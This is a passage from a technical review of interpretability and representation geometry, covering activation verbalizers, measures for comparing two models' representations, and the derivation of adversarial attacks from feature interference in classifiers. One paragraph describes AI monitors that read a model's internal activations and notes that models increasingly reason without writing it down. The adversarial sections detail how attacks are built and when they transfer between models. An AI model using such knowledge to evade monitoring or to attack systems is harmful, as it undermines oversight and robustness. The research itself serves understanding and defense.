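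It is unclear whether training makes false claims in the descriptions more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased during training with the standard method. The paper attributes this to training to reconstruct a single point. Suppose one description fits representations that are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average squared error, so training does not favor the more accurate description. The paper's Flow-NLA method instead trains on the whole distribution of representations that fit a description. It slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of models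 without making the descriptions less useful.

A more basic objection is that the verbalizer may just be guessing the text that the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers this with models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three versions of one model received the same text, the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's representations from those of such fine-tuned models and verbalized the difference, which recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models.

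The objection applies more strongly to methods that aim to recover the input. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) reconstructs the source text from a single representation and has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on preferred reconstructions raised the gist score from 0.42 to 0.59 and the detail score from 0.50 to 0.62, out of 1. It also made the output more repetitive. The share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%. Even a perfect score would show only that the representation preserves the text and would reveal little about how the model uses it.

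Other tools produce single words instead of whole descriptions. Anthropic's Jacobian lens averages many Jacobians into one linear map per layer and uses it to read out the concepts a model represents there. The average can be poor because some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved version that groups similar representations, fits a Jacobian to each group and largely discards the groups with bad readouts.

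These tools are central to the new priorities that Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December 2026. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The need for this is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning reveals less. Some of Anthropic's production monitors already rely on such translations, but the team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

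## Comparing the spaces of two models

A map of one model's representation space may not apply to other models, because many geometric facts depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its representations. The model could use different coordinates and still produce the same outputs.

Take a layer whose representation h goes directly into a linear step with a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹, and the result stays the same:

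(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

Suppose a layer represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (1, 1) and a car as (3, 0), and the next step computes the score 2h₁ + h₂. The scores are 2, 3 and 6, and the cat is closer to the dog (distance 1) than to the car (distance 2). If we divide the first coordinate by 10 and multiply its weight by 10, the scores stay the same, but the cat is now much closer to the car (0.2) than to the dog (1). The cosine similarity between the cat and the dog also falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

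*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) makes the same point about transformers, where later layers can absorb M⁻¹. Any such change preserves the equivalence classes and the null space, and a linear probe can still read the same properties after its weights are adjusted. But distances, angles and singular values can all change.

Trained models have less freedom than this suggests. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the next layer can undo a linear change made before the ReLU only if that change reorders the units or multiplies them by positive numbers. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a stronger result for two networks that have no spare units and solve a hard enough task. If a linear map matches the networks at two adjacent layers, their individual units in the earlier layer must also match, up to order and scale.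 If the task needs only 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the layer's units match. Language models seem far from this ideal, judging by the weak matches De Varda and colleagues found between units.

The final embeddings of models such as CLIP and ImageBind can also be transformed in fewer ways without changing the output. These models classify by cosine similarity, which depends on the angles between embeddings, so the main transformation still allowed is rotating the image and text embeddings together.

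### Three measures of similarity

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same inputs, or on matched pairs such as images and their captions, and use a measure that ignores some changes of coordinates. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it subtracts the average representation and makes a table K of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. It then treats the two tables as long lists of numbers and takes their cosine similarity:

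CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

CKA is 1 if the spaces differ only by a rotation, a shift or a uniform change of scale.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that brings model A's representations as close as possible to model B's by minimizing the sum of ‖R·h_A(x) − h_B(x)‖² over all inputs x. If X and Y contain the representations of A and B, with one row per input, and YᵀX has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. Researchers usually center and rescale the representations first, so the measure ignores the same changes as CKA. Unlike CKA, it also provides a map that they can apply to new inputs.

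For each input, nearest-neighbor overlap lists the k closest inputs in each model and computes the share that appears on both lists. It uses distances only to choose these neighbors.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose model A places six inputs on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and model B places the same inputs at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. Every input keeps its nearest neighbor, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But CKA, which equals the squared correlation when each representation is a single number, is only 0.25. The reverse happens if model A places eight inputs at 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103 and 104, and model B swaps the middle two in each group of four. Every nearest neighbor changes, so the overlap is 0, while CKA is 0.999.

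CKA and Procrustes alignment can disagree too, because CKA gives extra weight to high-variance directions. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 10, and each also has ten unrelated directions with a variance of 1. Half of each model's variance is shared, so a Procrustes score scaled from 0 to 1 is 0.5. CKA squares the variances, so its score is 100/(100 + 10) ≈ 0.91.

### Scores for unrelated models

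A score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate this by shuffling the inputs of one model so that the pairs no longer match. For neighbor overlap, the expected score is then k/(m − 1) for m inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs. For CKA, it depends on the models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give it as

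√(d_A · d_B) / (m − 1)

where d_A and d_B measure how many directions each model's variance spreads over. Two unrelated models that each use 200 directions get an average CKA of 0.20 on 1,024 inputs. Larger models often use more directions, so they can look more alike for no other reason.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This also favors deeper models, because they have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

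To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, on shuffled pairs. They find a threshold c that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below, and convert the real score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to 0 if s is below c.

### The convergence claim

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did. Using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, they then compared each image's nearest neighbors in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its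 neighbors overlapped with those in vision models. The highest overlap was about 0.16, 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best one, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions. They also offer a mathematical argument about models that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. Such a model ideally learns dot products of

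f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If a and b occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1. If every event had exactly one image and one caption, the co-occurrence probabilities would be the same for images and captions, so an image model and a text model would learn the same dot products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and they expect the information that images and captions share to limit how similar the models can become.

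### Translation between text embeddings

The most striking evidence for convergence comes from text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate embeddings from one model to another using a million embeddings from each, with no text embedded by both.

The vec2vec method trains small networks that map both models' embeddings into a common space and out again. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's real embeddings. It also requires that an embedding return to its starting point when translated back, and that translation preserve the similarities between embeddings. This can only work if the cloud of embeddings has an irregular shape, because every rotation of a perfectly round cloud would fit equally well.

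Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the correct embedding was the closest to it among 8,192 candidates. It was in 82% to 100% of cases for models built on different base networks, compared with almost none without translation. Models with the same base network often matched perfectly without any translation, so some of the perfect scores are less impressive. Cosine similarity was a poor guide to success. Translating from IBM's Granite to GTE, vec2vec reached a cosine similarity of 0.87 and found the right text 95% of the time, while a simpler method reached 0.85 and almost never found it. GTE's embeddings probably lie in a narrow cone, so even wrong answers have a high cosine similarity.

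The method was less reliable further from its training data. On medical records, accuracy for translations between different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP's text embeddings, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead. Even imperfect translations are a privacy risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into a familiar model's space and recover information about the texts.

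### Images and text at a finer scale

The case for convergence between images and text is weaker. Among 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and may share little more than a broad topic with it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, an image model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make.

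Shi and colleagues object that an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. When the number of neighbors is kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap is indeed stable. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the stricter test can't explain the whole collapse in overlap between image and text models. Image and text models seem to have similar broad categories but to order the items within them differently.

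Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) trace part of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. With detailed captions written by people, the similarity of 21 language models to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59. Similarity to the vision model did not correlate significantly with skill at math problems.

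The highest image–text overlaps in this study were above 0.3, higher than the overlap between CLIP's own image and text embeddings. The measure looks for neighbors within each kind of input, so the gap between images and texts in CLIP doesn't affect it. Most of the agreement lies within about 100 dimensions, though the spaces have thousands. But Herbst and colleagues again used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results support convergence only at the coarse scale.

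| Models compared | Sample | Overlap for ten neighbors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | Up to 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 1,024 pairs with better captions | Above 0.3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two models of the same kind | 1,024 pairs | About 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 15 million pairs | 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |

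Researchers still dispute whether the overall shapes of the spaces are converging. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. After their correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

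Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the large model now looks less similar. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the correction did not reverse the trend. The objection seems fair, and it means neither result settles whether distances converge.

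Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch between image and text representations won't disappear with scale, because it comes from the data. In one example, two photographs of birds on branches have nearly identical captions (similarity 0.97) but unrelated image representations (−0.06). Across a large set of captioned images, similarities differed about three times as much between a vision model and a language model as between two models of the same kind.

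Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". The right answer was among the ten closest candidates more than 75% of the time for language models and less than 45% of the time for vision models. They conclude that no linear map can connect the two spaces. Strictly speaking, this is too strong, because in a space with more dimensions than the 746 concepts they tested, the concept vectors would normally be linearly independent and an exact linear map would exist. In practice, it matters more whether a map fitted on some concepts works for others.

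### How far a rotation can go

Murphy and Brostow compared models using the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word, the direction of change at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions of 300 other words from one model to the other. Steering with the rotated directions was 92% as effective as steering with directions mapped by the best unrestricted linear map. A direction from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, made a vision-language model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. Rotations also worked between language models and image classifiers trained without any text.

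Steering a model from "dog" to "elephant" only requires reaching the right category, so these results are compatible with the disagreement that Koepke and colleagues found at finer scales. Still, it is surprising that a rotation does nearly as well as any linear map, since models could stretch their spaces arbitrarily.

A theorem about deep networks made only of linear layers gives a partial explanation. It comes from *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), and Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain it in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. Most of the best solutions for such networks have different representations, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual noisy training method, leads two networks to representations that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, even if the networks differ in size and training data. Ziyin and Chuang also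 list at least six ways this can fail, and nobody has extended the theorem to nonlinear networks.

Small changes in the training method can change whether two models' spaces match. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, under idealized training without noise. The random starting values determine how its space is stretched, so two runs almost surely have a CKA below 1 no matter how much data they use. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, removes the difference. For some contrastive models, they proved that different training objectives can change the distances between points while preserving their order, so every neighbor matches but CKA stays below 1. Their experiments on ordinary trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions, so it is not yet a reliable guide to large models.

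### Transfer of attacks

Two models whose representations differ mainly by a rotation may respond to an attack in the same way or in completely different ways, depending on whether the attacker changes the input or directly alters an internal representation. An attack built on one model transfers if it also succeeds on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares these two kinds of attack.

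Suppose the first model computes a score w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a representation with H numbers. The second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. Both models give the same score for every input, so any change to the input changes both scores by the same amount.

Now add a change δ to the representation instead. The first model's score changes by w · δ and the second model's by w · Qδ. If the attacker can make a change of length ε, the best choice against the first model is to move along w, with δ = εw/‖w‖. The effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

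R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, so R has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/H. When H is large, a coordinate is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√H. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

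average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 1,024, |R| averages 0.025, so the attack has on average 2.5% of its original effect, and half the time it pushes the score in the wrong direction. By a bound in the same paper, the chance that |R| reaches 0.2, or 20% of the original effect, is below three in a billion.

To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on the small images in CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seeds, and each classified about 95% of images correctly. The researchers took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They optimized each change against one, three, five or seven of the networks and then tried it on networks they had not used in the optimization.

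Changes to the input pixels worked about as well on the new networks as on the networks they were built for, or slightly less well. Changes to internal layers worked on the networks they were built for but mostly failed on the new ones. Increasing the budget or optimizing over more networks did not help. The main exception was the first layer, where attacks occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. The budgets were large, at 0.25 to 1 in the max norm, so the experiment did not test invisible changes.

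In language models, too, attacks on internal representations rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they often did between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

Two spaces can have the same shape even when an internal change fails to transfer between them. In the mathematical example, the spaces have identical shapes and a CKA of 1, and an attacker who knew Q could restore the full effect by adding Q⁻¹δ to the second model's representation. Murphy and Brostow's fitted rotations do something similar for steering directions. We therefore can't tell from CKA whether an internal change will transfer unmodified, because CKA ignores the rotation that makes the change fail.

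Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Their derivation also assumes that both models compute the same function, which guarantees that input attacks transfer perfectly. It therefore can't explain why networks that compute somewhat different functions still share so many adversarial inputs. One proposed cause of this overlap is interference between features.

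## Predicting adversarial inputs from the geometry

A good map of a representation space would let us predict which small changes will fool the model. Predicting these changes is harder than finding them by search, because a search method like projected gradient descent only needs the gradient at one image, which it gets by running the model. A prediction has to come from something much simpler than the model, such as a list of feature directions and the angles between them, and it has to hold for images that nobody has attacked yet.

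*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether an adversarial change exists from whether an attack can find it. The theory defines the escape energy φ(x) of an input x as the size of the smallest allowed change that takes x to the decision boundary. If φ(x) is at most 0.1, some allowed change no larger than 0.1 reaches the boundary. A particular attack may still fail to find that change, because the gradients along the way may lead elsewhere. Huang describes the theory's scope as structural rather than algorithmic, so it mainly provides terms for stating predictions, not the predictions themselves.

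### Older explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial inputs to excess linearity, because many tiny input changes that all push a score the same way can add up to a large change in the score. This correctly predicts that changing an input along the gradient can fool a network and that random noise mostly doesn't, but it takes the network's weights as given. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but argue that it doesn't determine which directions are sensitive.

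Other explanations start from the number of dimensions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network was confident enough, then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread over. Images in the CIFAR-10 dataset contain 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the set for each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class had about 10.

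CLIP gave a similar result. The set of images that it matched closely to a text had an estimated dimension of more than 135,000, out of 150,528 for the whole input space. The estimate was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

A set that extends in almost every direction should pass close to almost every image, so a small change should be enough to move any image into any class. If this is right, robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this prediction across 18 networks, although the sets of even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions.

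That correlation is partly to be expected, because the estimated dimension also reflects how easily the network is fooled. The samples start as static, which varies evenly in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is easy to fool, each sample needs only a tiny change to reach 90% confidence and remains almost pure static, so the estimate stays near 3,072. Robust networks are also generally less confident, at 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold excludes more of their inputs.

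The geometry also predicts distances that are too large. In a toy calculation that treats each set as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, but the usual limit on changes to these images, 8/255 in the max norm, allows a distance of at most 1.7. The calculation gets the direction of the effect right, but it doesn't explain why adversarial changes are so small or predict which small change will work.

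Research on the shape of decision boundaries predicts the direction of the smallest successful adversarial change. Stevinson and colleagues summarize this research as showing that the boundary is nearly flat close to ordinary images, so this change is roughly perpendicular to it. If one class leads another by 0.6, and moving in the perpendicular direction shrinks the lead by 3 per unit of distance, the change has a length of 0.2. But finding that direction requires the gradient at that image, which makes this prediction barely different from an attack.

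Some changes fool a network on many images at once. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, cite these changes as evidence that the boundaries around different images share a small set of perpendicular directions. This comes closer to a map because it applies to images beyond the one being tested, but it doesn't explain why the boundaries have those directions.

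### Predictive but fragile patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that adversarial examples arise because image data contain patterns that predict the class but that a small change can erase or imitate. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them, even if people can't see them.

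The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then labeled them with that class. A picture of a dog altered slightly toward "cat", for example, would be labeled "cat". A person would consider the label a mistake, yet a new network trained on such pictures learned to recognize ordinary, unaltered images. Only the alterations connected the pictures to their labels, so the alterations toward "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

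*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among six facts about adversarial inputs that a theory should explain. Others are that the changes look like noise and that they transfer between models. Non-robust features explain transfer well, since networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns. But this explanation is about the data and leaves out how a network represents the patterns. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the representation matters because the same feature could be fragile in one network but robust in another that stores it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class.

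### Deriving the best attack from interference

Stevinson and colleagues derive the attack from the angles between feature directions. Features in superposition interfere only slightly on ordinary inputs, because these inputs activate few of them at a time. An attacker can activate combinations that ordinary inputs never contain.

To test this, they needed a network with known features, so they used the final layer of classifiers, where each class has its own direction. They began with a toy task. The input gives evidence for each class as numbers between 0 and 1, most of them 0, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. Because the rule is explicit, they could recompute the right answer after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

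The network compresses the input x into a shorter list h and computes a score for each class c:

h = Wₑx

z_c = w_c · h

Suppose an attacker wants class k to overtake class j. The difference between their scores is (w_k − w_j) · h. A change δ to the input moves h by Wₑδ, so the difference grows by

(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Among all changes of a given length, this product is largest when δ points the same way as the vector it is multiplied by. The best attack is therefore

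δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Each column vᵢ of Wₑ is the direction that input i adds to h, so the attack changes input i in proportion to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j). The attack makes a large change to any input whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, whether or not that input is related to either class.

For example, a network might store five classes, with one input each, in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. To change the classification from class 1 to class 2, the formula changes the five inputs in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The inputs for classes 3 and 5 change most. If the five directions were perpendicular, the proportions would be −1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

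Now let the evidence for the five classes be 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The right answer is class 1, and the network picks it, with a score of 0.57 against 0.50 for class 2. If we raise the evidence for class 3 by 0.04 and lower the evidence for class 5 by 0.04, the scores become 0.53 and 0.55, and the network switches to class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, and we haven't changed the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

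Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks predicted by the formula with those that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was 0.

The mathematics partly guarantees this agreement. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. The formula and the attack can still differ because the attack's loss also depends on the other classes. More informative experiments changed the geometry and checked whether the attacks changed with it.

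### Changing the geometry

When the compressed list had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network made the class directions perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget. In that case, an attack can change the network's answer only by changing which class has the most evidence, and then the new answer is right. Adding classes without adding dimensions steadily lowered the network's accuracy under attack.

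In another test, training kept one class perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not affect its inputs. The formula predicts this because vᵢ · (w_k − w_j) is zero for those inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues also varied which inputs tend to be active together. Networks tend to place features that often occur together so that they interfere as little as possible, so stronger correlations in the data leave fewer ways to arrange the directions. For each kind of data, they trained networks from different random starting values and tried the attacks from one network on another, using 45 pairs of networks:

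| Correlations in the data | Arrangement of the class directions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies from network to network | 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Neighbors on a ring of classes often active together | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

The pentagon shows why attacks fail to transfer. Suppose a second network also stores the five classes at the corners of a pentagon, but in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The change that fooled the first network now increases class 1's lead over class 2 by 0.09. Rotating the pentagon would make no difference, because the formula depends only on the angles between directions.

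Gupta and colleagues had derived the same immunity to rotation, but only for networks that compute exactly the same function. The networks here only learned the same task, so the result suggests that networks that compute somewhat different functions share adversarial inputs because similar data gave them similar angles.

### Interference in image classifiers

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained small vision transformers on images and added a narrow layer just before the final scores. The formula no longer applies directly, because many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the narrow layer. So they tested whether the class directions predict how an attack from class s to class t changes the scores of the other classes. For each other class c, the predicted change is given by the product w_c · (w_t − w_s). They correlated these predictions with the changes that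 the attack's pixel changes should cause according to the gradients at that image. They left out s and t because the attack is designed to change those scores.

In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the change also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted. The results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were:

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between prediction and attack | Average overlap of class directions | Accuracy on clean images |
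|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best in a network that misclassifies four in ten images, which is too inaccurate for practical use. In the most accurate network, the prediction explains little even though attacks still succeed, so something other than the overlap between class directions must cause most of the successful attacks there.

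Interference probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Any successful attack has to move the representation to the side that favors the target. In two dimensions, a random direction on that side has an average cosine of 0.64 with w_t − w_s, compared with about 0.25 in ten dimensions. The reported correlations cover only the remaining eight classes, so they aren't directly comparable to these cosines, but a high correlation is easier to get in two dimensions.

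The correlation also weakens as the number of classes grows. When the narrow layer had one fifth as many dimensions as there were classes, the correlation was 0.89 and 0.83 on two datasets with 10 classes, 0.61 on one with 100 and 0.52 on one with 200. It may be weaker still for models that distinguish thousands of things.

The effect doesn't require a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained a transformer with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck. As they increased the weight decay, the number of directions that contained 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a routine training choice, can therefore squeeze a network's classes together much as a narrow layer does.

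They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in a network with enough dimensions for its features, that may be something other than superposition. The test uses the class directions to predict which scores will move, but finding the pixels that move them still requires computing a gradient for each image.

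### Superposition and adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and robustness affect each other by changing each one and measuring the other. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them.

An attack on such a network activates many features slightly, in a combination whose interference adds up. The network can learn to ignore small readings, which removes most ordinary interference but not the attack's.

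Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. The sparser the data, the more features a network stored per dimension and the easier it was to attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the examples Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

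Robust networks were often more robust than we would expect from their level of superposition. So the number of features per dimension is not enough to predict vulnerability, and how the feature directions are arranged must matter too, as it does in the experiments on transfer.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect this result with non-robust features. In the same kind of toy network, Elimadi made 30 features strong and the other 70 one thirtieth as strong. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, whereas a normally trained network kept all 100 when the data was sparsest.

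The setup nearly forces this clean result. The attack can change an input by up to 10% of the average input length, or about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore erase or fake any weak feature, and a network trained under attack gains little by storing it. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are more interesting because they help with classification, whereas this toy network doesn't classify anything. Elimadi acknowledges that the imitation is only approximate.

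In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test whether adversarial training affects superposition but not whether superposition affects robustness, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They took versions of the image classifier ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training and trained sparse autoencoders on their representations. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its representations with a given number of features. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

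The autoencoder's error could also fall because the network discards information, leaving fewer features to rebuild. This would happen even if none of the directions had ever overlapped. Autoencoder scores can mislead in other ways too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations of their features.

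Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351 per image, while the single-step attack hardly changed it. Interference would produce such an increase, since the attacker has to activate many features at once. But the autoencoder may simply need more features to describe an unfamiliar representation. Rajaram and colleagues found that an attack changed hundreds of features in a vision-language model, and the same doubt applies to that result.

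### Weak directions inside vision-language models

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues studied much larger models, the vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, which have 4 to 7 billion parameters. They analyzed the singular values of individual weight matrices instead of the Jacobian of the whole model. A matrix with a singular value near zero almost erases the part of a representation along the corresponding direction.

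Suppose a layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.001. It turns the representation (0.8, 0.6) into (8, 0.0006). If an attack first rotates the representation to (0.1, 0.995), keeping its length the same, the output is about (1, 0.001). Most of the signal is lost, even though the attack never made any number unusually large.

Such weak directions are common. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in about a quarter of the matrices outside the attention layers in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and in 12% of those in Gemma 3. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then ran an existing attack designed to make a model's internal representations as different as possible from the originals. The attack doesn't use singular values, and it changed each pixel by at most slightly more than one brightness step. In the feed-forward (MLP) layers, the attacked representations still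 shifted toward the ten weakest directions, but not toward the ten strongest. The attention layers didn't show this pattern.

Salman and colleagues found that successful changes to an image follow the directions to which ImageBind is most sensitive. This need not contradict the previous point, since a pixel change can strongly affect an early layer because it pushes the representation to where a later layer will lose it.

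The researchers also used weak directions to design a stronger attack, and they attribute the differences between the three models to how many weak directions each has. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The new attack improved most over older ones on Qwen2.5-VL. The paper describes this model as having the highest proportion of weak directions, but the paper's own counts are slightly higher for LLaVA-1.5. The researchers chose which layers to target by trying each one on a small set of images and keeping those where the attack worked best. They wouldn't have needed this step if the geometry had predicted the vulnerable layers.

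### Robust accuracy and stable representations

If geometry is closely related to vulnerability, we should be able to roughly estimate a model's robustness by measuring how far an attack moves its representations. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares this movement with robustness in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Three networks had ordinary training, and each of the other 45 had adversarial training against one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation budgets.

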